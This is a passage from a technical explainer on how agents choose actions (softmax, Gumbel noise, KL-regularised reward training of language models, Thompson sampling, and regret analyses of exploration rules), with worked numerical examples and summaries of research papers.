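Suppose a resident usually goes to the restaurants scored 7, 6 and 5 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. After reading the guide, a resident with β = 1 goes to them with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. The average score rises from 5.50 to 6.06, and the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.30. At β = 0 the habit would not change, and at very large β the resident would almost always choose the 7.

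If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence equals ln n − H(p), and the rule reduces to ordinary softmax. For other references, an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts:

−KL(p‖π₀) = H(p) + Σ p(a) ln π₀(a).

The agent gets a bonus for randomness and another for taking actions that the reference already favours.

A suitable reference also corrects for duplicates. If the visitor gives each distinct restaurant a reference probability of 1/3 and divides the worst one's share among its ten listings, the choice probabilities return to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. But someone has to recognise that the listings are copies, which is harder when actions are only similar.

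*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) develops another interpretation of the penalty, in which it protects the agent against an imagined opponent who can lower the rewards.

### Argmax with Gumbel noise

An agent can also implement softmax by adding random noise to every score and then using argmax. The noise must be drawn independently for each action from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the high side. To generate each noise value, a program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −ln(−ln u)/β.

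Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, explain the result using waiting times. At a poster session where students arrive at an average rate of 8 per hour and professors at 2 per hour, independently and at random, the first person to arrive is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. Now write X for −ln u, which has the distribution of a waiting time for an event that occurs once per hour on average. Multiplying an action's noisy score by β gives

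β × s(a) − ln X = −ln[X / exp(β × s(a))].

The action with the highest noisy score is therefore the one with the smallest X / exp(β × s(a)). This quantity is a waiting time for an event with rate exp(β × s(a)), so the agent chooses the action whose event happens first. As at the poster session, the probability that an action's event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

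The method is useful because a program doesn't need to compute the sum in the formula, although it does need a random number for every action. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses it to sample text from language models.

The Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. Normal noise with the same standard deviation gives similar but not identical choice probabilities. When two actions' scores differ by one point and β = 1, the better action has a probability of 0.73 under Gumbel noise and 0.71 under normal noise.

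Every action gets noise of the same size, however much the agent knows about it. Huijben and colleagues describe a variant, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, that scales the noise separately for each action to limit regret.

In economics, the noise usually represents the part of a person's utility that the researcher cannot observe. A random-utility model assumes that each person takes the action with the highest total utility, including this hidden part. According to Train, A. A. J. Marley showed that the logit formula follows if the hidden part has an extreme-value distribution, of which the Gumbel is one type. Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974. On this view, 67 of 100 visitors go to the restaurant scored 7 because their tastes differ, and none of them chooses at random. Softmax fails in the bus example because a traveller's hidden reasons for liking one bus apply equally to the other,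 so the noise terms for the two buses are not independent.

### Where β comes from

The simplest way to choose β is to try several values and keep the one that works best. Someone with a target average score can solve for β numerically, since there is no simple formula for it. Psychologists estimate β and the other parameters of their models from people's choices.

A fixed temperature can become unsuitable as an agent learns, because learning changes the gaps between its scores. Many programs therefore start at a high temperature and gradually lower it. The agent then explores widely while its scores are poor and approaches argmax as they improve, provided the temperature falls neither too fast nor too slowly for the task.

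Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for training agents such as robots, adjusts the temperature automatically. It trains a policy network, the actor, to choose actions, and one or more critics to score them. The entropy bonus is also part of the targets the critics learn from. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) points out that a temperature is hard to choose by hand because the resulting entropy varies unpredictably between tasks and during training. The designer instead sets a minimum average entropy. The training program raises the temperature when the policy's entropy falls below this minimum and lowers it when the entropy is above. Because the minimum applies to the average, the agent can still act almost deterministically in some situations.

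An entropy target does not depend on the units of the scores. For the three restaurants, a target of 0.83 gives β = 1. If the guide doubles every score, the same target gives β = 0.5 and the same probabilities.

The designer still has to pick the target. A common default is minus the number of action dimensions, so a robot arm with six motors has a target of −6. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it depends on the width of the distribution. A uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.37, for example, has an entropy of about −1. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) combines this method with a schedule that lowers the target during training, making the agent less random.

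### Token probabilities in a language model

A language model also uses softmax, but its scores mean something different. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them.

During initial training, the network learns scores that make these probabilities match the training text. Franke and Degen note that such scores have no meaning of their own and serve only to produce the right predictions. A high score means that a token is likely to come next, not that writing it would be good. If most writers on a topic repeat the same mistake, an accurate model of their writing gives that mistake a high probability.

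Users can change the temperature, T, when they generate text. Dividing the scores by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The output becomes more typical of what the model has learned, which may not make it better.

At a temperature of zero, the program applies argmax to each token in turn, which can miss the most probable whole response. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A has two possible continuations, each with probability 0.5, while one continuation of B has probability 0.9. The program starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.30, although the most probable response starting with B has probability 0.36.

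### Reward training with a KL penalty

Reward training gives a language model's probabilities a connection to worth. Developers typically train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. Here the evaluator is the reward model, and each action is a whole response y. The reference π₀ is the language model before this stage. Training aims to maximise

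average reward − (1/β) × KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the language model's new distribution over responses to a given prompt. (Papers on language models often write β for the penalty's weight, which is 1/β here.) The derivation is the same as for restaurants, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short version. The optimum is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)),

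where r(y) is the reward. Taking logarithms separates the two influences on a response's probability:

ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + β × r(y) − ln Z.

One term reflects how likely the response was before reward training, and the other its estimated worth. If training reached this optimum, sampling from the model at temperature 1 would be a softmax choice among whole responses. The developer would have fixed β in advance by choosing the size of the penalty.

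The reference is essential because there are so many possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. With a uniform reference, a response that scored one point higher than all the others would need β ≈ 216 to have an even chance of being sampled. A trained language model used as the reference gives almost all of these responses negligible probability, so a much smaller β can have a large effect.

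Lowering the temperature after training differs from raising β because it also amplifies the differences in probability that come from the reference. Suppose the reference makes a stock answer 100 times as likely as an unusual one, and the unusual answer's reward is 2 points higher. At β = 1, the stock answer is still about 14 times as likely under the optimum. Doubling β reduces this ratio to about 2 to 1. Halving the temperature with β still at 1 would, if it acted on whole responses, square their relative probabilities and raise the ratio to about 183 to 1.

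The penalty also limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the kinds the reward model was trained on. Computing the optimum exactly would require scoring every possible response, so the training program samples responses, scores them, subtracts an estimate of the penalty and repeatedly adjusts the network.

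The result can differ considerably from the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses training in which a checker rewards each correct answer with 1 and each wrong answer with 0. In one example, the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. At β = 2, the optimum is correct 88% of the time. As β grows, the probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which preserves their original proportions. Without the penalty, a model that always gave the same correct answer would score just as well.

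A real network may be unable to represent this ideal distribution, and Dymetman argues that a large β then favours models that repeat a few answers. He compares two imperfect models on the same example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. Once β exceeds about 16, the second model does better on the training objective, even though it is much further from the ideal distribution. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for what several research groups have found in models trained on problems with checkable answers. These models are more often right on a single attempt, but over many attempts they can be less likely than the original model to produce at least one correct answer.

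*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few responses. The proof is sound, but a positive probability can be so small that the response is almost never sampled. Dymetman's model, for example, is repetitive even though it gives every answer a positive probability.

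A stronger penalty preserves more variety but can prevent the model from improving. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) tested penalties of different strengths while training a small language model on mathematics problems, and strong ones severely limited the increase in reward. A modified penalty, conditional KL, allowed higher rewards while maintaining the variety of correct answers. Some developers have dropped the penalty for long reasoning problems because they consider it too restrictive. Without it, the training objective does not favor one set of correct answers over another.

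## Posterior sampling: acting on one draw from the agent's beliefs

Thompson worked in the pathology department at Yale and was interested in how to plan research. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933), he wrote that nobody could object to using data, however meagre, to guide a decision that had to be made before more data could arrive. For example, a doctor who has seen the results of five patients still has to choose a treatment for the sixth.

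For actions that succeed or fail, the agent keeps the two counts α and β for each action. They define a beta distribution over the action's success rate x, with a density proportional to x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1). In the modern version of the procedure, which Russo and colleagues set out, the agent repeats three steps:

1. Draw one success rate at random from each action's beta distribution.
2. Take the action with the highest draw.
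3. Add the result to that action's counts, and leave the other actions' counts alone.

In the earlier example with three actions, where the agent has tried action 3 only five times, the draws in one round might be 0.61, 0.39 and 0.72, so the agent takes action 3. A success raises the probability of choosing action 3 again from about 18% to about 29%, and a failure lowers it to about 10%.

In the first step, the agent draws a plausible success rate for each action. Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading this as drawing a plausible outcome. Suppose the agent knows for certain that two actions succeed 60% and 40% of the time. It then always draws rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and takes the better action. If it instead drew a success or failure for each action and broke ties at random, it would take the worse action 40% of the time forever.

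The first step is also why posterior sampling takes each action with the probability that it is best. Here θ is the list of true success rates and θ′ is the list of draws. The posterior is the agent's distribution for θ, and θ′ is drawn from that same posterior, so action a is as likely to have the highest rate in θ′ as in θ. This property is called probability matching. It doesn't require beta distributions, and it holds even when beliefs about different actions are correlated, provided that the agent draws all the rates together from the joint posterior.

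The winning draw is not a good forecast of what the action will deliver, because a lucky draw helps an action to win.

### Sampling a whole environment

Posterior sampling also works when the agent has to choose a whole course of action. The commuter in Russo and colleagues' road network has a belief about the average travel time on each road. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of roads, so a separate belief about each route would be impractical. Instead, the commuter draws one travel time per road, finds the quickest route for those times with an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, drives that route, and updates the beliefs about its roads.

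In many problems, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next, as when a robot moves through a building. In these problems, the agent draws a complete environment from its posterior, including the rewards and how actions change the situation. It computes the best policy for that environment and follows it for a stretch, such as one game or one trip through the building. Then it updates its posterior with everything it observed and draws again.

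Keeping one draw for the whole stretch lets the agent follow a single plan long enough to learn from it. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor and believes that a charging point is equally likely to be at the left end or the right end, each 10 steps away. If the robot draws once, it walks straight to one end and learns in 10 steps whether the charging point is there. If it draws again at every step, it moves left or right at random and needs 100 steps on average to reach either end. When the stretch is very long, however, the robot may keep following a draw that its newer observations already contradict.

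### Spread matters and units don't

Posterior sampling and softmax can give similar probabilities in one situation and very different ones after a change in the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent's beliefs about two actions follow normal distributions. Action A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and action B has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so the probability that B's draw is higher is

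P(B) = Φ((0.9 − 1) / √(0.1² + 0.5²)) = Φ(−0.196) ≈ 0.42,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Softmax at β = 5 uses only the means and gives B a probability of 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or about 0.38.

| Change | Posterior sampling picks B | Softmax (β = 5) picks B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 38% |
| B's standard deviation falls to 0.05 | 19% | 38% |
| Every mean and standard deviation is 10 times as large | 42% | 0.7% |

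Better information about B makes it less likely that B is actually the better action, so posterior sampling chooses B less often, which softmax with a fixed β cannot do. To match posterior sampling's probabilities, softmax would need a β of about 3.1 in the first row and 14.8 in the second. With two actions, then, posterior sampling behaves roughly like softmax with a β that rises as the agent learns.

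Only the units change in the third row. The gap between the means and the width of the beliefs both grow tenfold, so their ratio, which is all that posterior sampling uses, stays the same. Softmax uses only the gap, so its choice probabilities change.

With two actions and normal beliefs, posterior sampling always chooses the action with the higher mean with a probability of at least one half. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this can fail with more actions. For example, suppose A is known to be worth 1, while B and C each have mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1. The agent chooses A only if its draws for B and C both fall below 1, which has a probability of 0.54 × 0.54, or about 29%. It chooses B and C about 35% of the time each, so it takes each of them more often than A, even though A has the highest mean.

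### Telling the rules apart in people

If two rules respond differently to uncertainty, an experimenter can vary the uncertainty and see which rule people's choices resemble. Gershman (2017) did this in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, with two experiments in which people chose between two options that paid points. In one experiment only one option's payouts varied from play to play, and in the other both did. He looked at the bias in people's choices, which is a preference for one option when both seem equally good, and the slope, which is how sharply the preference changes as the difference in value grows. Uncertainty changes the bias of an agent that adds a bonus for it, but changes the slope of an agent that samples. Gershman found both changes, and a model combining the two strategies fitted the data best.

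A later design by Gershman separated the two kinds of uncertainty more clearly. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) repeated it with 31 people in a brain scanner in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*. Each option was labelled safe or risky. A safe option gave the same number of points throughout a block of trials, and a risky option gave points that varied around a fixed average. The participants knew what the labels meant but had to learn the averages, which changed from block to block.

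When one option is risky and the other safe, swapping the labels changes which option is more uncertain but not the total uncertainty. Replacing two safe options with two risky ones raises the total uncertainty without making either option more uncertain than the other. The rules therefore make different predictions.

| Rule | One risky and one safe option | Two risky options instead of two safe ones |
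|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a fixed β | No bias | Same slope |
| Argmax with an uncertainty bonus | Bias toward the risky option | Same slope |
| Posterior sampling | No bias | Shallower slope |

In the formula for A and B, the fraction inside Φ is zero when the means are equal, so posterior sampling chooses each action 50% of the time, whatever the standard deviations are. When the means differ, greater total uncertainty makes the denominator larger and moves the probabilities closer to 50%.

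The participants were clearly biased toward the risky option, as an uncertainty bonus predicts. Their slope was shallower with two risky options, as posterior sampling predicts, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.07). Tomov and colleagues attribute the weak evidence to the small sample and note that earlier runs of the experiment showed the same pattern.

They also fitted a model to every choice, in which the probability of choosing the first option was

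Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V/TU).

Here V is the difference between the options' estimated values, RU is the difference between their standard deviations, and TU is the total uncertainty, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Pure posterior sampling would have w₃ = 1 and the other weights at zero. A model with only w₁ is close to softmax, and w₂ represents the uncertainty bonus. The estimates were 0.166 for w₁, 0.175 for w₂ and 0.005 for w₃. All three were significantly above zero, and the full model fitted better than any single strategy.

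These weights are far from what pure posterior sampling would produce. Taken at face value, the sampling term influences choices as much as the plain value difference only when total uncertainty falls to about 0.03 points, which can happen with two safe options but hardly with two noisy ones. The experiment is better evidence against a pure softmax, which predicts no effect of uncertainty, than for Thompson's procedure. People could also produce a shallower slope by lowering β when they feel unsure. However, Tomov and colleagues found that a motor cortex signal reflecting the combined value of the options varied more when total uncertainty was higher, as they would expect if the brain draws samples.

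People who relied more on either form of uncertainty earned more points. In simulations of the fitted models, the combined model earned the most and softmax the least. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, again found a mixture of strategies in two studies with 985 people.

### Voting among hypotheses

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives an unusual justification for posterior sampling in the essay *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*. He considers an agent that knows what it wants, gets good feedback and cares only about the next reward. The agent has several hypotheses about its environment, each with a posterior probability P(h), and each hypothesis implies a best action, a(h). Garrabrant compares three quantities that the agent could maximise when it sets p, the probabilities with which it chooses each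 action.

Expected-value maximisation averages the value of an action over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Plurality resembles an election in which each hypothesis casts P(h) votes for its best action. It maximises Σ P(h) × p(a(h)), so the agent always takes the action with the most votes. Posterior sampling replaces this ordinary average with a geometric one, which multiplies the terms after raising each to the power of its weight. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the agent then maximises

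Σ P(h) × ln p(a(h)).

If q(a) is the total probability of the hypotheses under which a is best, this sum equals Σ q(a) × ln p(a). Maximising it with a multiplier λ, as in the derivation of softmax, gives q(a)/p(a) = λ for every action. Since p and q both sum to 1, λ is 1 and p(a) = q(a), which is probability matching again. The agent has to randomise under a geometric average because a single zero makes the whole product zero, so it must give some probability to every action that might be best.

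Suppose an agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, which has probability 0.6, action X is worth 6 and action Y is worth 5. Under the second, which has probability 0.4, X is worth 2 and Y is worth 8. Expected-value maximisation selects Y, which averages 6.2 against 4.4 for X. Plurality selects X, which gets 60% of the votes. Posterior sampling selects X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time.

In this example, the agent would do best on a single choice by maximising expected value. Garrabrant's case for the other rules concerns hypotheses that the agent should distrust. An expected-value maximiser is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a very improbable hypothesis predicts a reward so large that it dominates the calculation. Under plurality and posterior sampling, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million gets one millionth of the votes, however large the reward it predicts.

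His main argument is about learning, and it uses a hypothesis that is correct in every respect but one. The hypothesis predicts that wolves will eat the agent if it takes a particular action, but the action is safe and sometimes the best one available. If this hypothesis starts with enough probability, both expected-value maximisation and plurality avoid the action. The agent then keeps avoiding it for ever, because the hypothesis predicts everything else correctly and so the agent never sees evidence against it. Now suppose that the agent uses posterior sampling, and that the wolf hypothesis has a probability of 0.6 and the truth has 0.4. On days when the action is best, the agent takes it with probability 0.4. The chance that it avoids the action on ten such days in a row is about 0.6%, and taking the action once without meeting wolves refutes the hypothesis.

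The usual fix for the other two rules is to add occasional random actions, as ε-greedy does. The agent then discovers that there are no wolves, but it keeps making random mistakes. Garrabrant shows that reducing ε over time does not always solve this. A hypothesis might predict wolves only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. If the agent explores on day t with probability 1/t, the chance that it never explores on any of those days is (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × …, or about 29%. It would then keep avoiding the action on those days, which might be the important ones. Posterior sampling tests the action on the days when the hypotheses disagree about it and stops exploring once they agree.

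Garrabrant sketches a proof that the probability of taking the best action approaches 1 if the agent gives the true hypothesis some prior probability and the best action is better than the rest by at least some minimum margin. When the agent takes a wrong action, the hypotheses that overrated it tend to lose probability relative to the true one.

The result is less comforting if the wolves might be real. Suppose the agent gives them a probability of 1%, and the action is worth 1 without them and −1,000 with them. The action's expected value is −9.01, but posterior sampling takes it 99% of the time. The agent ignores the size of a promised reward, which protects it from Pascal's mugging, but it also ignores the size of a threatened loss, even one that could prevent it from choosing again.

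### The lock with a million combinations

A reader replied to the essay with an example where posterior sampling does badly even though nothing is dangerous. A suitcase has a six-digit lock. On each turn, the agent can either pass and earn 9 points, or guess the combination and earn 10 points if it is right and 1 point if it is wrong. With a million equally likely combinations, a first guess earns 1.000009 points on average, so the agent should pass.

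Posterior sampling never passes, because passing is only the second-best action under every hypothesis. Each hypothesis is that a particular combination opens the lock, and if it were true, guessing that combination would earn 10 points. The agent draws a combination, tries it, rules it out if it is wrong and draws another. On average, it makes about 500,000 wrong guesses before it opens the lock, and each one earns 8 points less than passing would.

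Finding the combination earns an extra point on every later turn, so the guesses could be justified as exploration. The reader describes a variant where this justification fails, because an agent that passes can also test a combination without losing points. Passing agents then learn just as much as guessing ones and score far more points, but posterior sampling still guesses.

Plurality fails in the same way, so the geometric average is not the cause. Each combination gets one millionth of the votes and passing gets none. Both rules use only the best action under each hypothesis and ignore how close the other actions come. If the agent instead treats the combination as random within a single hypothesis, it averages over the combinations before choosing an action, and passes. Expected-value maximisation gives the same answer however the agent divides its uncertainty, but the choices of the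 other two rules depend on the division.

*Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* gives no general method for drawing this line. Garrabrant thinks where to draw it depends on the context, and warns of errors in both directions. An agent that puts everything into one hypothesis is back to expected-value maximisation and can be stuck with its fear of wolves. An agent that divides its uncertainty too finely may never settle on maximising anything. A reply to the lock example accepts that the search for a best action and the geometric average could apply at different levels, and defends posterior sampling by its long-run guarantees. Those guarantees are little use to an agent with a few hundred turns and a million combinations to try.

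### What the rule optimises

Thompson didn't derive his procedure from a goal, and for decades nobody could say exactly what trade-off between reward and information it makes. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, from October 2025, offers an answer for two actions. Let x be the expected true value of the agent's next choice, and let U be what the agent would expect if it could learn which action was better before choosing. Posterior sampling sets its choice probabilities so that x minimises

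(U − x)² + c × x.

The squared term is small when the agent chooses greedily. The other term penalises greedy choices, with a weight c equal to the covariance between the difference in the actions' true values and the sign of that difference. This weight is large when the agent is unsure which action is better and choosing the worse one would lose a lot of value.

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = U − c/2. For actions A and B above, U is about 1.157 and c is about 0.399, so x is about 0.958. Posterior sampling's probabilities give the same result, since 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.9 is about 0.958. When B's standard deviation falls to 0.05, c drops to about 0.06 and the agent becomes greedier.

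Any rule for choosing between two actions fits the equation if c is set to twice the rule's expected regret on the next choice, so the equation alone is not much of a discovery. The covariance formula is more informative because it allows a comparison with a rule derived from a goal. The researchers aim to minimise the sum, over all future choices, of the squared expected regret. A low sum also guarantees that ordinary regret grows slowly. Expected value is linear in the choice probabilities, but squaring makes this goal curved, so the best rule can randomise.

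This benchmark rule fits the same equation with a different weight, c, which is above zero only when one action offers more immediate reward and the other does more to reduce future regret. The researchers call this conflict "tension" and contrast it with the uncertainty that drives posterior sampling. In their example, action 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 10, while action 2 has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1. Action 1 looks better and taking it also gives more information, so there is little reason to take action 2. Posterior sampling still takes action 2 about 42% of the time, because action 1 might well turn out to be worse.

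Posterior sampling can also explore too little. Suppose one action is known to be worth 0, and the agent's belief about the other action's value is a normal distribution with a mean slightly below 0. The benchmark always tries the unknown action as long as this mean is no more than 0.276 standard deviations below 0. At that threshold, posterior sampling tries it only about 39% of the time.

In simulations with two success-or-failure actions, the benchmark had 30% less total regret than posterior sampling after 20 rounds. An agent that chose the best probabilities for the current round, assuming it would use posterior sampling from the next round on, closed about 90% of this gap. Multiplying c by a constant is simpler but doesn't work, because for any constant other than 1, there are prior beliefs under which the agent commits to one action for good while the other may be better.

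Posterior sampling differs more fundamentally from the benchmark when there are many actions, because it gives some probability to every action that could be best, whereas the benchmark never randomises among more than two at a time. But the benchmark requires the agent to work out how each choice would change its future beliefs and how valuable those beliefs would be. The researchers solved this exactly only when one of two actions is fully known, and approximately for two success-or-failure actions. Posterior sampling needs one draw and one search for the best action, so programmers can use it on problems where nobody can compute the benchmark.

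## Exploration under each rule

An agent that learns from its own choices sees results only for the actions it takes. If early bad luck makes a good action look poor, the estimate stays wrong until the agent tries that action again. The three rules differ greatly in how likely they are to choose it again.

### How argmax gets stuck

Russo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds each, using the three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The agent began with a uniform prior for each action and broke ties with a random ranking of the actions. Under posterior sampling, the agent chose the best action in the final round in the vast majority of runs. Under argmax, it kept choosing an inferior action in many runs, and the average regret per round never fell to zero.

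The design of the simulation is simple enough to work out how often this happens. An untried action has an estimated success rate of 0.5, so the agent leaves its first action only if that action's failures at some point outnumber its successes. For an action with success rate x above one half, the probability q of this ever happening satisfies

q = (1 − x) + x × q².

The agent leaves its first action if the first try fails, or if it succeeds and the lead then falls by one twice. The chance that it ever leaves is q = (1 − x)/x, where x is the action's success rate. This is 0.43 for the worst action and 0.25 for the middle one, so an agent has a 57% chance of never trying another action if it starts with the worst, and a 75% chance if it starts with the middle one. Each action comes first in a third of the runs, so in about 44% of all runs the agent never gets past an inferior first action.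 In some other runs it gets stuck on an inferior second action, so more than half of all runs get stuck on an inferior action. Averaged over all runs, argmax keeps getting about 0.08 fewer successes per round than the best action would.

### Adding random choices

The simplest repair is ε-greedy, whose random choices give every action an unlimited number of tries, so the agent eventually learns which is best. But the agent keeps taking bad actions even after it has learned this. With these three actions, a random choice loses 0.1 successes on average, so an ε of 0.1 loses 10 successes over a thousand rounds and 10,000 over a million. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear regret, and argmax has it too because some of its runs get stuck.

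Lowering ε over time reduces the reward lost to random choices. In a simulated shop that had to learn which products to offer, Russo and colleagues found that ε = 9/(9 + t) in round t worked better than any fixed value they tried. An agent with this schedule makes about 42 random choices in the first thousand rounds and about 62 more by the millionth. Posterior sampling still had lower regret in this simulation.

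ε-greedy also ignores what the agent already knows when it picks a random action. In the earlier example, where the agent had tried two actions a thousand times each and the third only five times, ε-greedy would test the second action, already known to be poor, as often as the uncertain third. This waste grows with the number of actions. The simulated commuter had 184,756 possible routes, and ε-greedy learned far more slowly than posterior sampling because random routes were rarely informative.

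### Softmax over average rewards

Softmax explores more selectively than ε-greedy, since it takes actions with low scores less often. In the most common version, an action's score is its average reward so far. With a fixed β, this version also has linear regret. If the values of two actions differ by 0.1 and β is 10, the agent takes the worse one 27% of the time even when its estimates of both are exact, so β has to rise as the agent learns.

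Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, studied how fast softmax's inverse temperature, β, should rise. They judged schedules against logarithmic regret, which grows in proportion to ln T over T rounds. In the long run, no rule that works across all such problems can do better. For two actions whose true values differ by Δ, they showed that β must reach about ln(tΔ²)/Δ by round t to achieve logarithmic regret, even if the scores contain no errors. They also showed that if β exceeds 2 ln t from the beginning, there are problems where regret grows linearly. When Δ is below one half, the required β eventually exceeds 2 ln t, so a schedule that rises fast enough to achieve logarithmic regret with accurate scores can leave the agent stuck on a worse action when the scores contain errors.

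Two actions are enough to show how a fast schedule fails. Action B always pays 0.5, while action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so A is better by 0.1. The agent tries each once, and A fails. A's average is now 0, and the agent takes it in round t with probability

p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(β/2)).

If β = 4 ln t, this probability equals 1/(1 + t²). It shrinks so quickly that its sum over all future rounds is finite, and the agent has about a 68% chance of never trying A again. Since A fails on its first try 40% of the time, at least 27% of runs lose 0.1 in every later round.

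At β = 2 ln t, the probability of choosing A in round t is 1/(1 + t). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to try A again eventually. But once the averages are accurate, β grows too slowly, and the agent would still take B about 14% of the time in round 10,000 and 6% in round 1,000,000.

One workaround is to keep β at 1 for a long initial period and then raise it sharply. This gives logarithmic regret, but the agent has to know Δ and the total number of rounds in advance. With two actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the initial period in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' theorem lasts about 120,000 rounds. They write in their abstract that every schedule in which β changes in only one direction is suboptimal, which is too strong because β never falls in this workaround. Their proofs cover only schedules in which β grows too slowly in the long run or too fast from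 the start.

### Scaling the noise by the number of tries

The underlying problem is that softmax treats an average of two rewards like an average of two thousand. To fix this, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, the variant of softmax that scales the Gumbel noise separately for each action. The noise for an action that the agent has tried N times is

(C/√N) × Z,

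where Z is a Gumbel random number and C is a constant that reflects how variable the rewards are. An action with four tries gets noise 50 times as large as one with 10,000. In the example with 1,000, 1,000 and 5 tries, setting C = 0.5 and centring the noise on zero makes the agent take the third action about 20% of the time and the second almost never. Posterior sampling gives 18% and almost never.

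Over T rounds, the regret of this method is at most proportional to the sum of σ² × ln²(TΔ²/σ²)/Δ over the inferior actions, where σ measures the variability of the rewards and Δ is the gap between an action's average reward and that of the best action. The squared logarithm makes this guarantee slightly worse than the ideal, but the method doesn't require Δ or T as inputs. With K actions, regret stays below 200σ × √(KT) × ln K whatever the gaps are.

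Gupta, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Almost Boltzmann Exploration*, keep ordinary softmax but interrupt it with short periods in which the agent tries every action equally often. With three actions and one choice of settings, the tenth such period has 30 forced tries and is followed by 3,072 rounds of softmax. They prove that regret grows at most in proportion to (ln T)^(1 + α), where the designer can make the positive number α small. The bound also contains a constant that is enormous for small gaps. With a gap of 0.1 and the same settings, it includes a factor of about 2^4,400, so the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of rounds. Their experiments are better evidence for the method, because on several real datasets very small amounts of forced exploration were enough to match or beat the best competing algorithm.

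### Softmax trained by gradient

An agent can also train the softmax probabilities directly, without estimating the value of each action. Each action has a preference, which replaces β × score in the softmax formula. After taking action a and receiving reward R, the agent adds η × (1 − p(a)) × R to that action's preference and subtracts η × p(b) × R from the preference of every other action b. The learning rate η sets the step size. This method is called policy gradient, and more elaborate versions of it are used to train language models.

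Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the probability of the best action converges to 1 with a small constant learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this to any constant learning rate.

The example with actions A and B shows why this version of softmax keeps exploring. When A fails, the reward is 0, so the preferences don't change. Each time the agent takes B and receives 0.5, the gap between the preferences grows by η × p(A). As p(A) falls, these steps get smaller, and p(A) eventually shrinks like 1/(ηt). The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so the agent is certain to try A again. Mei and colleagues show that this holds in general, because the updates never make a probability fall faster than in proportion to 1/t.

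Convergence can still take an extremely long time. Mei and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions in which the initial policy chose the best action with probability 0.02 or 0.03. The policy eventually converged to that action, but only after long stretches with almost no progress.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) describes another cause of delay. Suppose that two actions are nearly equal and many others are much worse. As the probabilities of the bad actions fall, chance determines which of the two good actions gains nearly all of the freed probability. If it is the slightly worse one, the better one has to recover from a tiny probability. Lattimore proves, for a continuous-time approximation, that regret can then be linear over a very long period unless the learning rate is about as small as the square of the gap.

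*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, proves logarithmic regret for the ordinary version when the learning rate is small enough. For a thousand rounds with the actions whose success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the theorem requires a learning rate below about 0.00005. At that rate, the agent would still be choosing almost at random at the end.

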